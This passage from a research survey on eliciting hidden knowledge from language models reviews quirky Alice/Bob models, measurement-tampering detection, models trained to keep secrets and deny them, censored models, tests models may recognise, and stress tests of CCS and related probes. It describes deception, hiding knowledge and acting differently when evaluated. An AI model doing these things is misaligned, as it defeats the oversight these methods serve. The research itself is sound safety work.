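4. Collect answers from a zero-shot prompt, from the unsupervised method, and from the same model trained on the known statements with their reference answers.
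5. Score every answer twice, once against the proof and once against the experts' expectation.

A human simulator should output that ω equals 2, while a model that had worked out the truth and reported it should output that ω is greater than 2. The computer-checked proof lets us grade the answers without relying on anyone's opinion, which is rare for a question that experts got wrong.

But a single question isn't enough for the test. A model that answers "greater than 2" may have guessed, and one that answers "equals 2" may be repeating the experts or may have weighed the same evidence and come to believe the same thing. This last explanation is plausible because the proof was new mathematics, and an ordinary model answering in one step has probably not done the work needed to know the answer.

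Using more questions would make a high score from guessing unlikely. With ten conjectures that turned out against expert expectations, a model that guessed would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The set would also need conjectures that turned out as experts expected. Otherwise, a method that always contradicted expert opinion would get a perfect score.

Cases where the model really doesn't know the answer are harder to deal with. One option is to give the model enough time to look for a proof, keep only the questions where a proof checker accepts its proof, and then test whether it reports the result when the prompt includes expert opinions that contradict it. This ensures that the model has the knowledge, but it also makes the test easier than the real problem, because the tester could have read the proof.

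### Choosing a task for new tests

| Task | Human baseline | Source of the answer | Risk of leakage | Does a wrong human belief compete? | Did anyone test elicitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author gender | Five freelancers, 60% on 100 pairs | Authors' own statements | Moderate, since the corpus is old and public | Possibly, through stereotypes | Yes, but the gap is now about 3 points |
| Neuroscience results | 171 neuroscientists, 63.4% | Published abstracts | Low to moderate, through preprints | Little sign of it | Only by comparing perplexities, without a ceiling |
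| AI research results | Five researchers voting, 48.9% on 45 pairs | Benchmark scores | Low for ideas newer than the model | Yes, such as faith in complex mathematics | No, only supervised training |
| Next token | 60 people, 29% | The text itself | Low, as accuracy was similar on unseen text | No | No |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | Four grandmasters, 13 of 52 puzzles | AlphaZero's own moves | Low, as it learned from its own games | In the players, but probably not in the model | Yes, by teaching people |
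| Facts settled after a historical cutoff | Published opinion of the time | Later evidence | Low to moderate, through modern tools and training examples | Yes, if the tester selects for it | No |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Expert expectation, not yet measured | Computer-checked proof | Low before October 2026, high afterwards | Yes | No, proposal only |

Predicting AI research results looks like the most useful of these tasks for testing current unsupervised methods. Models beat people by 25 points, there are more than 1,500 test pairs, and the human bias is known. ICM would also work without changes, because the task is to compare pairs, as with the blog posts. Researchers would need fresh pairs for newer models and a much larger human comparison. With 400 pairs instead of 45, the standard error of the human score would fall from about seven points to 2.5.

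An unsupervised method that scored close to 77% on these pairs would show that the base model already had most of the ability and that the 6,000 labels were largely unnecessary. A score near 52% could mean either that the method failed or that the labels taught the model something new. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length could help tell which.

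## Models built or found to know more than they say

When a method fails to recover an answer, the model may not have known it. Researchers can largely remove this doubt by using a model they have good reason to think has the knowledge, either because they trained it into the model or because they confirmed that the model sometimes shows it. They choose a model whose ordinary answers hide or contradict that knowledge, then test whether the elicitation method can recover it. Such tests also tend to leave a wide gap between baseline and ceiling, which the author-gender task lacked.

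### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In arithmetic, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so a model given his name should reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78. In geography, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. The researchers trained eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

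The correct answer stays in the activations even when Bob's name is in the prompt. On hard questions, a probe trained on correct answers had an AUROC of 0.862 with Bob in the prompt and 0.867 with Alice.

The main experiment combines two difficulties, that people can check only easy questions and that the model's answers to hard ones are unreliable. The researchers therefore trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob. The baseline is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, 0.87. The table gives the share of the gap between these scores that each probe closed.

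| Probe | Correctness labels in training | PGR, trained on Alice's easy questions | PGR, trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.75 | Not applicable |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Only to choose the sign | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| First principal component | Only to choose the sign | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The two unsupervised probes did fairly well when someone first selected easy questions that the model answers truthfully. They did much worse when they trained on all the questions, as their inventors intended. A PGR of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.58. Including the hard questions did harm, even though being able to use them without labels is supposed to be the advantage of unsupervised methods. One possible reason is that, with Bob's prompts, the most prominent difference between the two texts may be the answer the model is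 about to give rather than the truth.

Encouragingly, CCS and the principal-component method rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers, though supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's lead over chance, on the kind of data it was trained on, was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule doesn't require the answers to the hard questions, so people could also use it when nobody has them.

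The unsupervised results depended heavily on prompt wording. With Mistral 7B, CCS had a PGR of 0.67 when every prompt followed one template and −0.01 when the prompts mixed ten or more templates. The best supervised probe fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every varied prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 0.52.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns what probe outputs across the layers usually look like on Alice's easy questions, and flags unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A user could use its flags to decide which answers to distrust, but the detector doesn't try to recover the correct ones.

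People already know, or can work out, everything these probes recovered. In some datasets, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* a statement is true, so the wrong answer is arguably an honest report of Bob's opinion. This makes a quirky model a reasonable small-scale version of the human simulator, although the person it simulates follows one simple rule.

### Sensors that can be fooled

Christiano and colleagues' vault inspired a test bed in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) in which the sensors can be wrong. The test bed generates short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include a diamond. In some programs, which the researchers call fake positives, the diamond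 is gone but all three measurements indicate that it is there.

A model first learns to predict the measurements on 5,000 trusted programs, which are simple enough that the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The method must then rank the real positives above the fake ones without being given the correct answers for the untrusted programs.

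The technique that worked best overall uses failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something must have interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish programs with inconsistent measurements from trusted programs, hoping it would also detect tampering that had fooled all three sensors. The probe's AUROC was 0.93 with a model of 350 million parameters.

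They could also choose a cut-off for the probe without using correct answers, by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the unlabelled scores. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives and actually let through 3.8%.

Three other datasets gave weaker results. In the first, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target, and judged both what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there. The second was a convoluted text-editing task. On both, the tampering probe did best but fell well short of a probe trained on correct answers. The third dataset tested whether programs that pass their tests can be classified as correct or incorrect, and no technique significantly beat the simplest baselines. Even training on the correct answers worked poorly there, so the models may not have had the knowledge.

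The diamond result may not involve existing knowledge either. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the models mostly used patterns in the generated programs rather than knowledge of code from pretraining. If so, the probe recovered something the models learned while being trained to predict the measurements.

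These methods use no correct answers for the cases that matter, but they rely on the trusted programs, so they are not strictly unsupervised. The knowledge is not superhuman either, since a programmer could trace what happens to the diamond. Roger and colleagues also argue that tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts, because failed attempts can leave evidence. A model that had worked out whether a physical theory was true might leave no such evidence.

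### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. There were three kinds:

- **A secret word:** the model gives hints about the word but never says it. The training set had 300 conversations.
- **The user's gender:** the model gives advice suited to a man or to a woman, but denies knowing which the user is. This took 500 examples.
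- **An encoded instruction:** the model follows an instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. This took 43,000 examples.

The training text never states the word or the gender, so the model has to infer it. To check that the models had learned the gender, the researchers asked them questions whose correct answer depends on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original model when it was told the gender.

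A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective was to write the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply and let that model continue. This succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. Techniques that read the activations also helped, but less.

Almost nothing worked when the auditor asked directly for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking in another language helped. An earlier proof of concept by the same team, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had recovered the word both with and without access to the model's activations.

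The failures on direct questions occur because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it. CCS can fail for the same reason. The secret-word model's activations were much more informative when it was giving hints about the word and so had to retrieve it.

The techniques needed no labelled examples of the secret under test, but Cywiński and colleagues tuned them on separate examples from the same models and told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. An auditor who knows that the secret is the user's gender has only two answers to choose from. People put these secrets into the models, but nobody could give such a precise hint about a discovery that no person has made.

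Anthropic's *AuditBench* has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models are trained not to admit to. The AI agents that investigate these models sometimes fail to form the right hypothesis from the evidence a tool gives them, so a low score may be due to a poor investigator rather than a poor elicitation technique.

### Topics that developers trained models to avoid

Some publicly released models already withhold knowledge. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know more than they usually say. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to test elicitation methods without first planting hidden knowledge in them.

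They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the test. The answer key has more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor the topics. A different model checked the facts.

Three of the techniques did especially well:

- **Document completion:** the researchers drop the chat format and have the model continue a text that contrasts a censored assistant with an unbiased one.
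- **Examples:** the prompt starts with 16 questions on other subjects and the model's own correct answers.
- **Honesty training:** the researchers fine-tune the model on honest answers that have nothing to do with the censored topics.

The researchers took ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Document completion | Examples | Honesty training |
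|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 60.9% | 49.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.1% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% | Not tested |

None of the techniques used information about the censored facts, so they could hardly have taught the models those facts. The results are therefore unusually clear evidence of elicitation. But some of the gains may have had little to do with honesty, since filling the prompt with ordinary chat and fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped considerably. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such techniques work partly by disrupting the model's ability to hide information.

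The best techniques were not fully unsupervised. The examples had to be correct answers, although to other questions. Document completion needed no labels, but the researchers chose its wording using ten questions with known answers, and the text said the model's usual answers were censored. People who want superhuman knowledge from a model may not know in which direction its answers are wrong.

Having the model grade itself comes closer to unsupervised elicitation. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as though another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to truthful and untruthful answers, was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller Qwen model scored 83% on this task but 34%, worse than guessing, when asked to confess to its own inaccuracies.

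The study did not test CCS or ICM. Researchers could test them on the 31 facts in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026), each paired with false alternatives of the kind a censored model would prefer. One model with 8 billion parameters strongly favoured the true statement that the government sent troops against protesters in Tiananmen Square, but just as strongly rejected the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may have suppressed its knowledge of the second fact, or it may never have learned it.

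That uncertainty comes from not planting the knowledge. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also uses questions on censored topics, to test probes that detect deception. A separate language model labels each answer as truthful or deceptive after seeing only the question and the answer. It can detect a false answer, but not whether the model that gave it had the knowledge to answer correctly.

None of these withheld facts is superhuman knowledge, since people outside China can read about them freely. Under the answer key, a response also can't earn credit for a fact that GPT-4.1 mini does not know.

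### Is planted knowledge easier to find?

Knowledge that researchers add in a short round of training may be stored more simply than knowledge from pretraining, which would make elicitation look too easy. Something like this happened in the first draft of the secret-keeping study. The secret-word and gender models had been trained on little except their secrets, which biased their activations towards those secrets. As a result, reading the activations worked unrealistically well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding more than ten unrelated chat examples for every example involving the secret.

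*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found the same problem in 33 specially trained models. An automated investigator could identify the purpose of the training by comparing the models' activations before and after fine-tuning, even on seemingly unrelated text. This fine-tuning left far stronger traces than ordinary chat training did. A method that appears to uncover a model's knowledge may therefore be detecting a side effect of how researchers put that knowledge there.

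Some planted facts are less conspicuous. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether probes could distinguish false facts implanted with synthetic documents from genuine knowledge. The probe classed some of the false facts as genuine, even after the researchers made the task easier by removing implanted true facts from its training data. Where it did detect a difference, that may have been because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, not because the model disbelieved them.

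The objection also applies less to quirky and censored models, because many of their facts came from pretraining and the later training mainly changed when the models report them. Alice's correct labels may have made the truth easier to find in quirky models, though. The type of fine-tuning made little difference on average, as probes on quirky models had a mean PGR of 0.56 when the researchers trained a small set of added weights and 0.53 when they trained the whole model.

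Censored models have less of this problem, but the training that censored them may also be shallow. If some ordinary chat data is enough to weaken their avoidance of censored topics, methods that succeed on these models may not work on a model whose false answers are more deeply ingrained.

### Withheld answers and answers nobody can check

A more serious objection is that withholding knowledge differs from having knowledge that people cannot check. People have already written down the censored facts, so the correct answer may be the most likely continuation once something disrupts the later training. If the conclusion is superhuman, removing the model's reluctance to speak could instead produce a fluent statement of what people already believe.

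The two situations overlap, because training on mistaken human judgements can suppress correct answers much as Bob's labels do. If a future model gives false answers for this reason, methods that work on quirky and censored models are a sensible place to start. Mallen and colleagues add that a method can be useful without being more accurate than people, if it makes different mistakes from theirs.

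This reply is convincing for knowledge that training has suppressed, but much less so for knowledge that has never been put into words. Bob's mistakes are also probably much less salient to the model than human beliefs would be. In a harder version of the quirky model, Bob would give the wrong answers that real people gave to questions with an independent answer key.

Failure on these tests is also hard to interpret. Writing the start of the model's reply for it did little to reveal the secret word, because training had suppressed that word. An ordinary base model has had no such training, so a method that fails to find the secret word could still draw out a base model's knowledge of science.

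### When a model recognises a test

A capable model might notice that a situation is artificial and respond differently than it would in normal use. *Believe It or Not* raises a similar concern that a sufficiently intelligent model, if it knew how researchers implant facts, could use traces of that process to infer that the implanted facts may be false.

DeepSeek-R1 already does something milder. After 16 example questions, its written reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and this seemed to make it more willing to answer the sensitive question. Its answer depended partly on what it inferred about the conversation, so its score may not predict how it would answer someone else.

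Recognition is probably not a major problem for the older tests. The quirky models have at most 12 billion parameters, and the models that predicted the diamond measurements are even smaller. The censored models also give their false answers in everyday use, so researchers can observe them without inventing a scenario.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a simple check for stronger models, in which researchers give a model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation and compare the quality of its work. An elicitation study could instead compare the number of facts recovered. The comparison would detect a reaction to the label, but a model that recognised both versions as tests might behave the same way in each. Questions from real conversations would be harder to recognise as tests, though many would have no answer key.

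## Tests designed to make the methods fail

Quirky and censored models test whether a method can recover knowledge that training has hidden. Other researchers change the questions instead of the model, adding some property that an unsupervised method might find instead of the truth. These tests began as a challenge to contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe using a loss that is low when the probe gives a statement and its negation opposite probabilities. Burns and colleagues had argued that truth has this consistency and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach an equally low loss.

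### Why the loss does not single out truth

Take any such property, and let h(q) be 1 if question q has it and 0 if it doesn't. The text x⁺ answers the question "Yes" and x⁻ answers it "No". Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The loss can't be negative, so no other probe can have a lower one. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h(q), so the probe gives the value of the chosen property, whatever that property is.

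For example, one probe might track truth and another whether the question is about an animal.

| Question | Truth probe, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) | Animal probe, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Is France in Europe? | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Is France in Asia? | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

The animal probe gets half the answers wrong, but its loss is as low as the truth probe's.

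Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers while keeping the same loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are replaced with 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.01. After the change they are 0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 0.9, so the consistency loss is still 0.01.

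This proof uses a corrected confidence loss, which is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, which needlessly biases the probe towards low probabilities. In the example, the corrected loss is 0.01 both before and after the change.

The proofs show that these other probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can only read properties that the model's activations represent linearly. The loss doesn't determine which of these properties the probe learns. That depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no argument that these make the probe more likely to learn truth.

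In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem later found out more about what determines which feature CCS finds. They trained probes on Llama 2 with one part of the loss removed at a time. Probes trained with only the consistency loss, which is meant to capture the logic of truth, were 60 to 70% accurate on five datasets. Probes trained with only the confidence loss were 81 to 100% accurate, close to full CCS on most of the datasets. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, so CCS tends to find whatever differs most strongly between the two texts in each pair. In many datasets that is truth, because researchers wrote the pairs to differ in truth.

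### Inserted words

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else stands out. They had Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points and also tried two simpler unsupervised methods, principal components and clustering.

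Without the inserted words, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Principal components and clustering separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified the reviews accurately, so the activations contained the information. Picking the CCS run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, does not prevent this failure, because a probe for the inserted word can have an equally low loss.

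It may seem odd that the word could have this effect, since both texts in a pair end with the same one and it should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the activations by d_B when the next word is "Banana" and by a slightly different amount, d_S, when it is "Shed". CCS subtracts the average shift, (d_B + d_S)/2, from every pair. This leaves

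+(d_B − d_S)/2 for Banana and −(d_B − d_S)/2 for Shed

These remainders have opposite signs, so a probe can use them to tell the words apart while satisfying the consistency loss.

The explanation also suggests a remedy. Laurito and colleagues average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which should remove most of the information about truth, and cluster the pairs by what is left. They then subtract averages within each cluster. If all the Banana pairs are in one cluster, the average shift there is d_B, and subtracting it leaves none of it for the probe to find. They tested this on Mistral 7B, first with inserted words and then with a character's opinion of each review.

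| Distraction | Method | Usual averages | Averages within clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Inserted words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| A character's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| A character's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The remedy recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, but it is easiest to use when the distraction divides the examples into clear groups.

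### A character's opinion

Real datasets may well contain people's opinions, though they are unlikely to have "Banana" at the end of half their questions. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect became clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

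These probes may not have represented what Alice believes. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could instead check whether the two words match.

A subtler version avoids this problem. In the prompt, Alice sorts short texts by topic correctly, except that she refuses to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers then asked about a new text that she had not yet sorted. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. These probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task. Methods based on principal components and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

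Laurito and colleagues could only partly reproduce these results. With Mistral, Alice's stated opinion lowered the accuracy of most CCS probes to chance, but only a few learned to predict her view. Her stated opinion also often misled probes on other models, though less than in the original study. On three models, they found no effect from the unstated opinion. There is therefore good evidence that opinions can mislead CCS, but how often they do varies widely between models.

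The wording of a question can matter even when nobody adds a distraction. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral whether various claims were true, some of which reflected common misconceptions. A principal-component probe was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with one that also said to interpret claims literally and beware of myths. A supervised probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the relevant information was apparently available either way but easier to find with the second. Someone without reference answers wouldn't know which prompt to use.

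Schouten and Bloem found a distraction that nobody had planted in COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. One question asks what happened after a man cut in front of the narrator in a long line. The correct answer is "I confronted him" and the alternative is "I smiled at him". CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA. The direction that best separated the pairs tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, while the next best direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. A researcher might not have thought to look for the emotional tone of the answers.

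Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to eliminate distractions like "Banana" but not opinions. A person's beliefs are also roughly consistent, so more rules about what truth must satisfy may not exclude them. Burns has suggested that a model has only a few truth-like features, in which case people could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

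### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues argue that Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) addresses this problem by requiring labels to be logically consistent and each label to be predictable from all the others. Their own test shows a limit of this approach, since ICM did no better than guessing when the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

The model, Llama with 70 billion parameters, could surely have detected the word "sun". If it had labelled every sun poem as better, each label would also have been perfectly predictable from the others once the pattern was clear. But the search starts from random labels and adds the ones the model finds most probable, and nothing in the model's idea of a good poem makes labels that favour the sun more probable. Wen and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can only elicit concepts that are salient to the model.

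In the Banana experiment, a strong feature drew probes away from a concept the model represented well. This test shows a different problem with salience, because the model could detect the sun but had no reason to connect it with the question. A model may therefore represent superhuman knowledge that an unsupervised method doesn't find, since the truth must also stand out when the model reads the question.

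In a fairer test of elicitation than the poems, researchers would tell the model which property to judge and then check whether a more salient property replaces it.

### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan and colleagues did this in February 2026 with a wider range of methods. They tested CCS, principal components, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a probe trained on easy labelled questions, and several combinations. They compared these with baselines (zero-shot prompts, prompts with random labels, and random probes) and with ceilings (prompts and probes with reference answers).

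Their first task was to compare two solutions to a school maths problem, one right and one wrong. They added one of three distractions to the problems, choosing at random which solution it would favour:

- **Agreement:** the prompt says that a professor gave a particular answer, which matches one of the solutions.
- **Punctuation:** one solution has extra or altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks instead of full stops.
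- **Tense:** one solution is in the past or future tense.

Adding the professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

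A method that loses 10 points of accuracy can still be judging most problems by the maths. The professor is right half the time, so a method that always agreed with him would score 50%. If a method is normally 90% accurate and follows the professor on a quarter of the problems, its accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. A professor's opinion is ordinarily some evidence about the answer, so a model that can't do the sum without writing out the steps has some reason to rely on it. On these problems the opinion was random, but the unsupervised methods had no way to detect that.

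The clustering method of Laurito and colleagues did not appreciably improve CCS or principal components here, even though it had worked with Alice, a similar distraction on a different task.

### When the prompt asks for one thing and the method finds another

The next datasets already contained a distracting feature. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for whether they are factually correct and whether they lean left or right. The two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones. This was still true when the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, except for ensembles of principal components, which combine the predictions of many probes.

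The model in this experiment had 8 billion parameters and may have lacked the knowledge to judge whether many of the statements were true. That could explain a low score on the facts, but it doesn't explain why the answers followed political leaning. A method that found no relevant knowledge should have produced answers unrelated to either label. Instead, a user who asked for facts would have received a fairly good classification of left and right.

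Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. The task was to decide whether a comment was toxic or, depending on the prompt, sexually explicit. Toxicity was the more salient feature. Even when the task was to identify sexual content, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual content, or better. The exception this time was bootstrapped prompting, and ensembles of principal components did not help.

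Someone who tested on only one dataset might have concluded that such ensembles solve the problem (if it was LIAR) or that bootstrapping does (if it was Civil Comments).

### Unbalanced training sets

An unsupervised method may have to look for something rare. For example, most of the commands an AI agent runs will be harmless, and a user who doesn't know which are malicious can't balance the training set.

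Canavan and colleagues explain that this should in theory be a serious problem for CCS because it subtracts averages. Suppose the activations have the value +1 along some direction for true texts and −1 for false ones. Let c be the share of examples for which "Yes" is correct. The average for the "Yes" texts is then 2c − 1, and after subtracting it, the variance along this direction is 4c(1 − c).

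| Share with the correct answer "Yes" | Average subtracted | Value left for a true "Yes" | Value left for a false "Yes" | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | None in the set | 0 |

When 99% of the examples have the same truth value, the variance along the truth direction is 96% lower than with an even split, and other features are likely to be more prominent. At 100%, the probe has no variation in truth to learn from, and the same happens when every answer is "No".

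The maths results only partly fit this. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100%. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and principal components did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did at least as well as with the balanced set.

The calculation assumes that the model represents all false statements as equally false, which may explain the surprising result. Some wrong solutions contain an obvious blunder, while others look convincing. If the model represents the convincing ones as partly true, its activations still vary along the direction for truth, even though every solution is wrong. Activations for correct solutions may vary less along that direction. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by measuring how much a supervised probe's scores vary among wrong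 solutions and among correct ones.

Unbalanced data hurt the methods' performance more in a realistic setting. The researchers used 3,438 sequences of ten shell commands, which are instructions to a computer's operating system. GPT-4o mini wrote most of them while carrying out ordinary tasks. In about a third of the sequences, it also secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

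Even with balanced data, the results were mediocre, which *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes to salient features such as length. With the 8-billion-parameter model, CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75 with either model. The probe trained on easy questions was unaffected because it never saw those sequences. Although it had learned only from statements about which of two numbers is larger, it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

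An AUROC of 0.87 may still be too low to be useful when malicious sequences are rare. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, one possible threshold catches 79% of the malicious sequences and wrongly flags 21% of the safe ones. If 100 out of 10,000 sequences were malicious, that threshold would correctly flag 79 sequences and wrongly flag about 2,080.

The dataset also has a flaw that could help a method. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe might have partly learned to recognise which model wrote the commands. This makes the good result harder to interpret, and the poor results are more worrying because they came despite this possible help.

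### Questions without a factual answer

Canavan and colleagues used their mixture of maths solutions and political claims to test whether methods recognise questions that have no decisive answer. GPT-4o mini had rewritten the political claims to remove anything that could be objectively right or wrong, so only those claims should get middling scores.

To compare a method's confidence on the two subjects, they calculated its relative confidence. If G is the set of scores on maths and P the set of scores on politics, then

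relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where Var is the variance of a set of scores and μ_G and μ_P are the averages. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. Some invented scores show how the measure behaves.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
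| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| Half 1.1, half 0.9 | Half −0.9, half −1.1 | 0.5% |

In the last row, the method has sorted the examples by subject and hardly distinguishes right from wrong within either.

All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, 60% means the political scores are spread 82% as widely as the maths scores. The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting judged the maths well but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, as confidently as it marked maths answers.

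A supervised probe did much better when the researchers trained it to give political claims a score of 0.5. The model's activations therefore contained enough information for a probe to treat political claims differently from school maths questions. But subjects this different are easier to tell apart, and the training required someone to label the political claims as having no factual answer.

CCS's failure partly results from this artificial mixture. Bootstrapping's failure is more likely to happen in practice, because a set of hard research questions will probably also mix questions of fact with questions of taste or value. A user who can't check the answers would have no sign that the method had begun to report political opinions as facts.

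### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. They combined many probes in an ensemble, hoping that at least one would track truth even if the most salient one didn't. The second direction was the useful one on COPA, which suggests this could work. They also added easy labelled questions, which could indicate which salient feature is truth.

They built ensembles from random probes or from principal components. In some, every probe counts equally once the researchers have reversed those that disagree with the rest. In others, a probe's weight depends on how well it does on the easy questions:

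weight ∝ exp[(AUROC on easy questions − 0.5) / 0.1]

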